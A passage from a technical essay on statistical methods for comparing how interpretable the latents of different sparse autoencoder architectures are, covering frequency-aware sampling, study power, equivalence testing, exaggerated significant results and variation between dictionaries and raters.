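Even at the upper bound, there is a 92% chance that the raters saw none of an architecture's very frequent latents. The chance that they saw at least one across all 405 ratings would be 22%, and is probably lower because Gated SAEs had fewer such latents. The same paper's automated scores covered 1,000 latents per SAE, which would include 0.6 very frequent ones on average. A researcher would have to draw almost 17,000 latents to expect ten very frequent ones.

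Yet 79 latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens would supply at least 7.9 active latents on the average token, more than a tenth of the active latents in an SAE with an L0 of 75. The study's finding of similar ratings therefore applies to the other 99.94% of latents, and does not conflict with the same paper's observation that very frequent latents are less interpretable.

Dictionary width affects how likely a random sample is to include these latents. If an SAE with 16,384 latents also had 79 very frequent ones (a hypothetical figure), they would make up 0.48% of the dictionary, and a random sample of 135 would have a 48% chance of including at least one. The distribution of firing rates also matters. If one SAE with 131,072 latents has 50 that fire on 20% of tokens, and another of the same width has 500 that fire on 2%, both groups average 10 active latents per token. A sample of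 135 has a 5% chance of including at least one of the 50, but a 40% chance of including at least one of the 500. Even in the second SAE, the sample would contain only half a latent from the group on average, so the effect on the total would be less than half a percentage point.

Anthropic's team scored a random sample of 100 latents blind and found no discernible difference between the SAEs. The team then looked separately at the TopK latents that fire most often, because these have an above-average effect on the reconstruction.

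### Share of latents and share of activations

Interpretability can refer to two different averages. Let $y_i$ be 1 if people would call latent $i$ interpretable and 0 otherwise. The interpretable share of latents, $U$, counts every latent once. The interpretable share of activations, $A$, counts each latent in proportion to its activation frequency $p_i$:

$$U=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i y_i,\qquad A=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,y_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i\,y_i$$

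The difference between $A$ and $U$ is $A-U=\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)/\bar{p}$, so they are equal only if interpretability and frequency are uncorrelated. Because the average frequency $\bar{p}$ is tiny in a wide dictionary, even a small covariance can produce a large difference.

The table gives an illustrative case with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 75. People would answer Yes for 10% of the very frequent latents and 70% of the others.

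| | No very frequent latents | 79 firing on 10% of tokens | 79 firing on 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token from this group | 0 | 7.9 | 23.7 |
| Interpretable share of latents | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Interpretable share of activations | 70% | 64% | 51% |

Sampling latents uniformly would show no difference between these three SAEs, but someone reading the latents active on a given sentence would find the third SAE much harder to understand.

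Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, criticise uniform sampling because it does not penalise an SAE for having frequent latents that are hard to interpret. When they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, not all the latents that activated had a clear explanation. Someone doing this samples latents by activation, so they may find a smaller share interpretable than the published figures suggest.

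Smith and colleagues weighted automated scores by how often each latent fires. They were comparing SAEs for chat models, so latents that fire often in chats counted for more. They found the weighted scores hard to interpret because the weights depended on the text used to measure frequency. A uniform average depends less on the choice of text, although the text still determines which latents fire at all and which examples people see.

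It is better to choose latents in proportion to how often they fire, by drawing at random from a list of every activation in a body of text, than to sample them uniformly and weight the ratings by frequency afterwards. If a small uniform sample contains no very frequent latents, weighting cannot make up for their absence, and if it happens to contain one, that latent can dominate the average.

Picking a random token and then one of its active latents makes every activation equally likely to be picked only for TopK, where every token has the same number of active latents. Suppose one token has a single active latent and another has three. This method picks the single latent half of the time, although it accounts for only a quarter of the activations. In a comparison of TopK with JumpReLU, the method would overrepresent latents from tokens with few active latents, but only for JumpReLU.

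### What raters see of rare and frequent latents

How often a latent fires also affects its rating by changing the share of its activations that a rater sees. In 10 million tokens of text, a latent that fires on one token in a million has about 10 examples. The average latent in a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 75 has about 5,700, and a latent that fires on 10% of tokens has a million. A display of the 15 strongest examples would show all of the first latent's examples, the top 0.3% of the second's and the top 0.0015% of the third's. A rater asked whether the passages have something in common would therefore be judging everything the first latent fires on, but only a tiny extreme of what the third fires on.

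Rarity can raise or lower a latent's rating. If all ten examples of a rare latent come from copies of the same software licence, the rater can confidently answer Yes but can't tell whether the latent responds to licences, to legal language or to one phrase. If the ten come from unrelated texts, the rater may miss a real but faint pattern in so small a sample and answer No.

Cunningham and colleagues left out latents with too few examples. A rule that requires at least $n$ examples from a text of $N$ tokens excludes latents that fire on less than about $n/N$ of the tokens, so the size of the text affects which latents are eligible. If the rule requires 20 examples, the cut-off is one token in 500,000 for a text of 10 million tokens and one in 50,000 for a text of one million.

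The Yes, Maybe or No scale can also favor latents with uniform examples. Anthropic's raters scored consistency and complexity separately, so a latent that fires on a single token, such as an opening bracket, could get the top score of 5 for consistency but only 1 for complexity. A single Yes, Maybe or No doesn't separate the two, so an SAE full of single-token latents could look better than one whose latents respond to broader ideas.

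There is some evidence that very frequent latents have more varied examples. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measures the variety of tokens on which latents fire by entropy, where $h$ bits corresponds to $2^h$ equally common tokens. In one SAE, a group of 20 latents with a median frequency of 32.5% had a median entropy of 10.3 bits, or about 1,270 tokens. A much larger group in the same SAE, with a median frequency of 0.86%, had a median entropy of 7.9 bits, or about 230 tokens. But variety did not increase steadily with frequency. In the study's other SAEs, groups with a median frequency of about 3% had an entropy similar to or lower than that of the rarer latents.

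### Sampling within frequency bands

Researchers can control the mix of rare and frequent latents by sampling from each frequency band of a dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses this approach to compare a standard TopK SAE with two SAEs that need less storage because they limit each latent's direction to 7 or 200 of the activation vector's 512 entries. All three had 4,096 latents and $K=64$, so their latents had the same average frequency, 1.6%. The researcher took 25 latents from each SAE, spread across its own frequency quartiles. Two language models scored each latent's coherence from 1 to 5 based on its 15 strongest examples, and were not told its SAE or frequency.

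| SAE | Mean coherence (95% interval) | Latents given a concept label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 (3.21 to 3.96) | 100% |
| Directions with 200 entries | 3.72 (3.34 to 4.06) | 96% |
| Directions with 7 entries | 2.83 (2.43 to 3.27) | 84% |

Sampling by frequency quartile within each SAE prevents one SAE from contributing mostly frequent latents by chance, which could easily happen with only 25 latents, but it does not equalise frequency across SAEs. The top quartile might begin at 2% in one SAE and 4% in another, and a difference like this could explain part of the 7-entry SAE's lower score. With about six latents per quartile, the study is also too small to show whether coherence fell more among rare or frequent latents.

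Sampling by frequency quartile is also unlikely to include very frequent latents. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the top quarter contains 32,768, and at most 79 of those would fire on more than 10% of tokens. Six draws from that quarter have about a 1.4% chance of including one, practically the same as 25 draws from the whole dictionary. To study such latents, researchers need to define a band by frequency, such as "over 10% of tokens", and sample it much more heavily than its share of the dictionary.

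Using common bands for all groups creates a different risk, which Jedryszek and Crook (2026) discovered in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied a TopK SAE trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure and processes amino acids instead of words. They asked whether "stable" latents, which reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start, are easier to interpret than unstable ones. They compared two kinds of latent within one architecture, but a comparison of architectures could go wrong in the same way.

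Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most and least stable latents, matched on activation frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. With so few interpretable latents in either group, the groups would look equal even if they differed greatly at other frequencies.

They then sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, 50 from each of three bands, and kept 141 after screening. They gave a language model the odd-one-out test that Paulo and Belrose had used, with five stretches of protein in place of the text passages. A latent passed if the model was right at least half the time. Nine of the 17 stable latents passed (53%), compared with 8 of the other 124 (6.5%). Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that they chose this frequency range after seeing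 that stability mattered most there, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in a range chosen beforehand.

They also checked, without using a language model, how well each of 12,204 latents from 21 layers matched known biological labels. For each band, the table gives the share of well-matched latents among stable latents divided by the share among all latents.

| Frequency percentile | Bands set across all layers | Bands set within each layer |
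|---|---|---|
| Below 20th | 1.88 | not given |
| 20th to 60th | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| 60th to 80th | 1.08 | 1.47 and 1.44 (lower and upper half) |
| Above 80th | 1.03 | 0.97 and 1.02 (lower and upper half) |

Stability made no difference among the most frequent fifth of latents under either definition of the frequency bands, which fits the failure of the first comparison. Between the 60th and 80th percentiles, the result depends on how the researchers defined the bands. Layers differ in how often their latents fire, so a band set across all layers contains more latents from some layers than from others. Researchers comparing architectures must also choose between common bands and separate bands for each architecture, and should check whether the choice changes the result.

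The test may be harder for frequent latents. The latent is not supposed to fire on the odd stretch of protein, but Jedryszek and Crook found that it did in 5.8% of trials, mostly for the most frequent latents. One latent fired on the odd stretch in 22 of 24 trials. These errors barely affected their overall results because their sample came from the lower frequencies. In a sample of very frequent latents, the same errors could make interpretable latents look uninterpretable.

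The percentiles are a poor guide to SAEs trained on language models. With 256 of 2,048 latents active at a time, the average latent in this SAE is active on 12.5% of amino acids, more than 200 times the average in a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 75. The researchers counted a latent as firing only when its activation reached at least 60% of its maximum, which happens less often. The amino acid itself also explained much of the language model's success. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted passed 16 of the 17 latents that the language model had passed. Latents may therefore have passed more because their examples were uniform than because they had biological meaning.

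### When to equalise frequency

Whether to equalise firing frequency between groups of latents depends on why the groups differ. In the Boltz-1 study, frequency could plausibly affect both whether a latent reappears in another SAE and whether people can interpret it. Adjusting for frequency was therefore reasonable, but using a sample that covered only one end of the frequency range was a mistake. When two SAEs differ in frequency because one has more latents, training them at the same width removes that cause.

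When L0 and width are equal, any remaining difference in frequencies is an effect of the architecture. Researchers can then report the comparison both with that difference and without it, using the same ratings, if they record each latent's frequency. Let $w_b$ be the share of an SAE's latents in band $b$ and $r_b$ the interpretable share within that band. With bars for the average of the old and new SAE, the difference in the interpretable share of latents splits into two parts:

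$$U_{\text{new}}-U_{\text{old}}=\sum_b \bar{r}_b\,(w_b^{\text{new}}-w_b^{\text{old}})+\sum_b \bar{w}_b\,(r_b^{\text{new}}-r_b^{\text{old}})$$

The first sum is the effect of having more or fewer latents in each band, and the second is the effect of clearer latents within the bands. In the earlier invented example, the new SAE had 40% frequent latents instead of 10%, and its latents were 5 points better in both bands. The first sum is −9 points and the second is +5, so the overall loss is 4 points.

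Latents in the same band may represent different things, so the second sum does not necessarily mean that the new encoder represents the same concepts more clearly. If one architecture splits "French text" into separate latents for recipes, legal notices and poetry, those latents will fall in a rarer band, where they are compared with the other architecture's latents for concepts that really are rare. They may get better ratings because French recipes are easy to recognise, even if both architectures represent rare concepts equally well.

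The calculation also requires both SAEs to have latents in every band. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a group of latents that fired more than 10% of the time, and the Gated SAE had none. Nobody can estimate how clear Gated latents would be in that band, and leaving it out would remove the latents that people have found hardest to interpret.

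## What difference a rating study of a given size can detect

Even when two SAEs have the same width, L0 and training, and researchers sample their latents fairly, the ratings will differ because one sample will happen to contain a few more clear latents than the other. These chance differences shrink as people rate more latents, so the number of ratings determines how small a real difference a study can detect. Neither the Gated study nor the JumpReLU study includes a calculation of how small a difference its sample could detect.

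### False positives, power and the minimum detectable difference

A significance test can give a false positive, which is a significant result when the architectures are equal. Researchers limit this risk by choosing a significance level, usually 5%. The test can also miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size.

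*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates statistical power with an example in which 65% of all people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. Researchers who ask 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but those who ask 25 will find one only about 30% of the time. By convention, a study with less than 80% power is called "underpowered".

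A study's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference it can detect with 80% power. The study may still detect a smaller difference, but will miss it more than one time in five.

### Deriving the formula

The simplest case is the share of latents that receive a Yes, counting Maybe and No together. Suppose people would answer Yes to a share $p$ of an SAE's latents, and researchers collect $n$ independent ratings. The observed share then varies around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The difference between two architectures varies more than either share, because luck can raise one and lower the other. The two variances add up, which gives

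$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is now the average of the two shares.

A two-sided test at the 5% level treats a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, since the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For a study to pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

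$$(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE}=2.80\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

### What the JumpReLU study could detect

The table shows the formula's results for several sample sizes if people answer Yes to 60% of latents, a rate chosen for illustration. The JumpReLU study had 135 ratings per architecture overall and 45 at each sparsity level.

| Ratings per architecture | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable difference | Power if the true difference is 10 points | Power if it is 5 points |
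|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 points | 29 points | 16% | 8% |
| 135 | 12 points | 17 points | 39% | 13% |
| 380 | 7 points | 10 points | 80% | 29% |
| 1,500 | 3.5 points | 5 points | over 99% | 80% |

With all its ratings pooled, the study could reliably detect a difference such as 68% against 51%. At a single sparsity level or site, the gap would have to be about 29 points. The earlier evidence suggested that architectures may respond differently to L0, but with 45 ratings per level, the study would detect that effect only if it were very large.

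Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. Each of the five raters judged 81 latents. Each would have had to judge about 230 to detect a 10-point difference between any two of the three architectures, and about 900 to detect a 5-point difference.

The assumed share of Yes answers matters less than the sample size unless that share is very high. With 135 ratings, the detectable difference falls from 17 points to 14 if 80% of answers are Yes, and to 10 if 90% are. Comparing three architectures requires three pairwise tests, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the 17 points to about 19. All these figures are calculated as if the ratings were independent, which is optimistic if some raters give consistently higher scores than others or some dictionaries receive them.

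Comparing the published bars by eye is an even less sensitive test. At 60% Yes, the intervals that Rajamanoharan and colleagues drew around each share extend about 8 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the shares differ by more than 16 points. In a direct test, a difference of 12 points would be significant. A reader who takes overlapping intervals to mean that the shares are equal would have an 80% chance of noticing a difference only if the true difference were about 22 points.

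The automated scores in the same paper cover 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, or roughly 50,000 latents per architecture, and the average score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. A human study of 135 latents per architecture could easily have missed a difference that small, so the two results do not conflict. The automated comparison is weakened, as the researchers point out, by grouping together SAEs with very different levels of sparsity.

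### What the Gated study could detect

The Gated study scored answers from 0 to 2 and analysed differences within pairs, so the formula for shares does not apply directly. We can instead work out the standard error from the published 90% interval, which runs from 0 to 0.26 for all the ratings. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about half the interval's width divided by 1.645, or 0.13 / 1.645 = 0.079.

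The researchers used a one-sided test, which has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable difference is then (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.079, or about 0.20. That is equivalent to 20 in every 100 latents moving up one step, or 10 in every 100 moving up two steps, from No to Yes. A two-sided test would raise the minimum detectable difference to 0.22.

The next table gives the power for a range of true differences. The last column uses the standard error of the MLP results, about 0.137, which follows from their interval in the same way. (The calculation treats the average difference as normally distributed. The study's rank-based test would give slightly different figures.)

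| True difference on the 0–2 scale | Power with all 171 pairs | Power with the 57 pairs at MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 18% |
| 0.13 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 98% | 71% |
| 0.40 | over 99% | 90% |

If Gated latents were truly 0.13 points better, a study of this size would find a significant difference about half the time. Researchers would need about 390 pairs for 80% power to detect that difference with a one-sided test, or 495 with a two-sided one.

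The 50% figure does not explain away the study's p-value of 0.060. Using it to argue that the effect is probably real and the sample was just too small is a "post hoc power" argument, an approach that Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call fundamentally flawed. Power calculated from the observed effect depends entirely on the p-value, as the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains, so it adds no evidence to the p-value. In a one-sided test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a power of 50%, and 0.060 to about 46%.

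The table instead shows how often a study with 171 pairs would succeed if the true difference had some hypothetical value. The row for 0.13 has no special status and is useful mainly for planning a follow-up. Using power this way after a study is still a fallback. In advice on an East Carolina University page, a sample-size calculation made before the study comes first, the width of the confidence interval second, and power at a relevant effect size a poor third. The published interval is therefore a better summary of the Gated study than this table.

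The researchers also could not have added pairs until the p-value fell below 0.05. Card and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps collecting data and testing will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no difference. A follow-up needs a sample size fixed in advance or a stopping rule designed for repeated tests.

### What pairing saves

Pairing makes a comparison more precise if the two ratings in a pair tend to rise and fall together. If individual ratings have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the two ratings in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, then

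$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference within a pair})=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The required number of pairs shrinks by the same factor, $1-\rho$. In the Gated study, the two latents in a pair are unrelated, so $\rho$ is probably small.

The study's standard error allows a rough estimate of $\rho$. It implies that differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.03. If 60% of the answers were Yes, 20% Maybe and 20% No, differences between unpaired ratings would have a standard deviation of 1.13. Then $\rho$ would be about 0.17, and the 171 pairs would be worth about 205 unpaired ratings of each type. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed answers. With 70% Yes and 15% each of Maybe and No, pairing would have reduced the number of ratings needed by only about 3%.

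Pairing reduces the required sample size much more when two systems answer the same questions. In an example from Card and colleagues, two language models answer 64% and 66% of questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 90% of them. If both models answer the same questions, researchers need about 2,000 for nearly 80% power to detect the 2-point difference. If each model answered its own random set, they would need about 8,900 per model.

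Latents from different dictionaries have no such shared question. Researchers could create one by pairing each latent with the latent in the other SAE whose direction is most similar, so that a rater compares two versions of the same French latent. This might raise $\rho$ considerably, but it would leave out latents that only one of the architectures learns, and the architectures may differ most in those latents.

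A matched analysis would have made the JumpReLU study slightly more sensitive. The minimum detectable difference would fall from 17 points to 16 if $\rho$ were 0.1, and to 15 if $\rho$ were 0.2. The study's limited sensitivity therefore comes mostly from its size.

### Which differences are realistic

Whether 17 points is good enough depends on how much architectures really differ. The comparisons so far have used different scales, so the table expresses each difference as a share of its scale's range. These shares show roughly how large the differences are, but they do not make the scores equivalent.

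| Comparison | Who or what judged | Difference | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated minus ReLU, all sites | People | 0.13 on a 0–2 scale | 6.5% |
| Gated minus ReLU, MLP outputs | People | 0.40 on a 0–2 scale | 20% |
| End-to-end minus local SAE, equal L0 | Language model | −0.01 to 0.03 on a score with a maximum of 1 | −1% to 3% |
| End-to-end minus local SAE, equal loss rise | Language model | 0.02 to 0.10 on the same score | 2% to 10% |
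| Standard SAE minus SAE with 7-entry directions | Language models | 0.76 on a 1–5 scale | 19% |

Most of these differences are 10% of the scale or less. The two larger ones are special cases, because one is the highest of three results by site and the other involves an SAE with severely restricted directions.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports a much larger gap. It proves that the usual SAE encoder, with a single matrix and a simple activation function, cannot always find the correct set of active latents, even when the activation vector contains enough information to identify it. It then tests the common worry that stronger encoders produce less interpretable latents.

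They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. One had a standard ReLU encoder, and another had an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third used a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which has no trained encoder and instead searches for a good combination of latents in 100 small steps for each batch of inputs. For each of 500 random latents per method, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the latent's ten strongest examples and the tokens it makes more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4o used the explanation to judge new examples on which the latent did or did not fire.

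| Encoder | Median F1 score | L0 | Normalised squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | about 0.6 | 35.7 | 0.061 | 11% |
| MLP | 0.83 | 31.1 | 0.055 | 22% |
| LCA | about 0.6 | about 18.6 | 0.070 | none |

The gap here is 0.23 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. By the formula above, 500 latents per method could detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in a share near 60%, so random variation in which latents were drawn is a minor concern for a gap this large.

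However, the MLP dictionary used 13% fewer latents per token (L0) than the standard SAE, and sparser SAEs tend to get higher automated scores. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In layer 6 of the end-to-end comparison, raising the local SAE's L0 by 62% lowered its automated score by about 0.11. At the same rate, a 13% difference in L0 would change the score by roughly 0.03, although the two comparisons use different automated scores. The LCA dictionary was much sparser than either of the others and still scored no higher than the standard SAE, but O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to poor tuning. Its L0 also depends on a cut-off, since none of its activations were exactly zero and the researchers ignored those below 0.00001.

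The standard SAE's median F1 score of about 0.6 is also a weak reference point. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a judge who called every example active would score higher, at 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). So either the standard SAE's latents were unusually hard to explain or the scoring procedure worked badly for them.

O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, which is impossible because the maximum for 1,500 scores is 1,499. They may have entered several scores per latent, in which case the test treated related scores as independent, or the figure may be wrong. A correct test would very probably also be significant, because the gap in medians is large, but it would still describe only one trained dictionary per method. O'Neill and colleagues say that the MLP encoder's advantage over the SAE needs further investigation.

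The study suggests that a large change to the encoder could have a large effect on interpretability, and 135 ratings per architecture would probably be enough to detect a 23-point gap in human ratings. But Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all keep the simple encoder and differ mainly in which activations they set to zero. For comparisons among them, it is more sensible to plan for a gap of 5 to 10 points. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 380 ratings per architecture, and a 5-point gap takes about 1,500.

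Small samples are common elsewhere in research on language technology. Card and colleagues examined 117 experiments from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, each comparing human ratings of a new system's output with ratings of its best competitor's. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, was underpowered under typical conditions when the true difference was less than 20% of the scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, adds that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because better systems differ less often and more subtly. Comparisons of SAE architectures may have the same problem if each new design improves only slightly on the last.

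### Showing that two architectures are equivalent

If two architectures truly differ by 10 points, a study with 135 ratings of each will find no significant difference 61% of the time. Because this result is likely whether the architectures are equal or moderately different, it is only weak evidence that they are equal.

This matters more for SAEs than for most new methods. Researchers who want to show that their system is better have a reason to run a large study, because a small one will probably fail to show it. But researchers who claim that a new SAE is no harder to interpret are hoping to find no difference in the ratings, and a smaller study is more likely to miss one.

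In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero as in a standard test, and check whether the data rule this out in both directions. Regulators require this kind of evidence from makers of generic drugs, who have to show that their product is absorbed like the original.

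With a margin of 10 points, the test works as follows:

1. Calculate the observed difference in the share of Yes answers and its standard error.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the new architecture is less than 10 points worse.
3. Test at the 5% level whether it is less than 10 points better.
4. Conclude that the architectures are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. If 60% of latents receive a Yes and the true difference is zero, the number of ratings needed for 80% power is

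$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{0.10^2}\approx 410$$

per architecture. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the study can now fail on either side, so each side can account for only 10% of the failures. With 410 ratings, the 90% interval extends 5.6 points either way, and the test succeeds if the observed difference is less than 4.4 points.

The number of ratings needed rises quickly if the architectures differ slightly. If one is truly 5 points better, which is still within the margin, researchers need about 1,190 ratings of each architecture.

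The JumpReLU study was too small to show equivalence within a 10-point margin. With 135 ratings per architecture and 60% Yes answers, the interval around the difference between two architectures extends 9.8 points either way. Two architectures would count as equivalent if both received 81 Yes answers, but not if one received 81 and the other 82. Even truly equal architectures would tie only about 5% of the time. The margin would have to be about 17 points for a study of this size to have 80% power to show equivalence. "Similarly interpretable" is a fair description of the charts, but the sample was too small to establish similarity in any strict sense.

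In the Gated study, moving 10 in every 100 latents from No to Yes changes the average score by 0.20, so 0.20 is a comparable margin on its scale. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 0.26. The study therefore rules out Gated latents being worse by 0.20 (non-inferiority), but it does not establish equivalence, because the interval extends above the margin. Showing equivalence with the same margin would have required about 230 pairs and a true difference close to zero.

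The choice of margin is a judgement about usefulness that statistics cannot settle. Someone who opens ten latents and finds that five make sense instead of six may accept that loss in exchange for a more accurate reconstruction, but someone who needs to explain every latent involved in a particular output may not. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the ratings, since afterwards they could always pick one wide enough for the result.

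### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large observed difference can be statistically significant. With 45 ratings per architecture, the smallest significant difference is about 20 points. If the true difference is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least four times the true difference, and about 9% of significant results will favour the less interpretable architecture.

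Researchers call these Type M errors, for magnitude, and Type S errors, for sign. Card and colleagues recommend estimating both, together with power, by simulation:

1. Assume a true difference and describe how the ratings arise, for example by setting the shares of Yes, Maybe and No for each architecture.
2. Generate an artificial study of the planned size.
3. Run the planned significance test on it.
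4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The power is the share of artificial studies that give a significant result in the right direction. Among the significant results, the exaggeration is the average size of the estimated difference divided by the true difference, and the Type S error is the share with the wrong sign. The method also works for designs that the formula for shares does not cover, such as pairs of three-level ratings or raters who differ in strictness. Its results depend on the assumed values, so Card and colleagues advise trying a range of them.

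In one example, where two language models differ by 2 points, a test with 500 questions has about 25% power, and its statistically significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. A study large enough to detect a difference reliably can therefore also measure its size without much distortion.

In the human SAE studies, the result most vulnerable to this problem is the Gated advantage of 0.40 at MLP outputs, which is based on 57 pairs. Its standard error is 0.137, so a one-sided test requires an observed difference of at least 0.23 for significance. The table shows the average significant estimate for several possible true differences, calculated with a normal approximation instead of a simulation.

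| True difference at MLP outputs | Average estimate when significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 5.8 times |
| 0.13 | 0.31 | 2.4 times |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.2 times |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.1 times |

If the true difference were only 0.05, estimates that reached significance would still average 0.29, so the large, significant published estimate is weaker evidence about the true size than it seems. But 0.40 is high even allowing for this exaggeration. If the true difference were 0.13 at all three sites, only about 5% of studies would find a difference of 0.40 or more at any of them. A true difference of 0.20 to 0.30 at MLP outputs would fit the data well.

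Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results for all three sites, whether or not they were significant. The exaggeration arises when a reader picks out the MLP figure because it is the significant one and uses it as the expected effect in a new study. Planning for 0.40 would require only about 40 pairs. If the true difference were 0.20, a study of that size would have about 33% power and would probably fail to replicate a real effect.

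## Variation from raters, dictionaries and automated judges

The sample-size calculations so far treated ratings as independent, but ratings come in groups. Several latents share a dictionary, several dictionaries share a layer of the language model, and each person rates dozens of latents. Ratings in the same group tend to resemble one another, so a second rating from the same group adds less information than one from a new group. Automated scoring makes it practical to rate far more latents, but it doesn't increase the number of dictionaries, and the automated judge makes errors of its own.

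### How shared dictionaries shrink a sample

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the ratings in a group are. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between groups:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC for dictionaries is 0 if every dictionary has the same share of interpretable latents, and 1 if each dictionary's latents are either all interpretable or all uninterpretable.

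Suppose researchers rate $m$ latents from one dictionary, and each rating has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\bigr]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of ratings by it gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally precise.

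In the JumpReLU study, each architecture's 135 ratings covered five latents from each of 27 dictionaries. With an illustrative ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the 135 ratings are equivalent to about 96 independent ratings. This raises the minimum detectable difference from 17 to 20 points. The table repeats the calculation for other values, again assuming that people answer Yes to 60% of latents.

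| ICC for dictionaries | Standard deviation of the Yes share between dictionaries | 135 ratings, five per dictionary, count as | Minimum detectable difference | 1,000 latents from one dictionary count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 135 | 17 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 130 | 17 points | 91 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 113 | 18 points | 20 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 96 | 20 points | 10 |
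| 0.2 | 22 points | 75 | 22 points | 5 |

Even an ICC of 0.1 means that dictionaries of the same architecture typically differ from their average by 15 points. At that ICC, the JumpReLU study would still lose little precision, because it took only a few latents from each dictionary. If all 135 latents had come from one dictionary, they would give about as much precision as nine independent latents.

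Some of the resemblance within groups does no harm to a comparison. A simple model of a rating adds up five influences:

$$y=\alpha_{\text{architecture}}+c_{\text{setting}}+r_{\text{rater}}+d_{\text{dictionary}}+\varepsilon_{\text{latent}}$$

Here "setting" means the combination of layer, site and sparsity level. The JumpReLU study balanced settings and raters across architectures, so the setting and rater terms cancel in the differences between architectures. The dictionary term remains because each dictionary belongs to one architecture. The relevant ICC for the comparison is therefore the one left after adjusting for setting and rater.

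Without that balance, raters could reduce the effective sample size more than dictionaries do. If each architecture had its own panel of five people, who each rated 27 latents, and the ICC for raters was 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 26 × 0.1 = 3.6. The 135 ratings per architecture would then provide about as much information as 38 independent ratings.

### Why a claim about an architecture needs several dictionaries

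Training an SAE starts from random weights, so two runs with identical settings produce different dictionaries. If researchers train $D$ dictionaries per architecture and rate $m$ latents from each, the difference between two architectures has a variance of

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{D\,m}\right)$$

Rating more latents reduces only the second term. With one dictionary per architecture, the first term stays at its full size. Even with unlimited ratings, the minimum detectable difference between architectures would then be 61 percentage points at a 60% Yes rate and an ICC of 0.1, or 19 points at an ICC of 0.01.

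Researchers with one dictionary per architecture also cannot estimate $\sigma_d$, so their significance test has to leave it out. The test can still show that the two dictionaries differ, which is enough for someone choosing between two published SAEs. But someone who plans to train a new SAE needs to know whether the difference would appear again.

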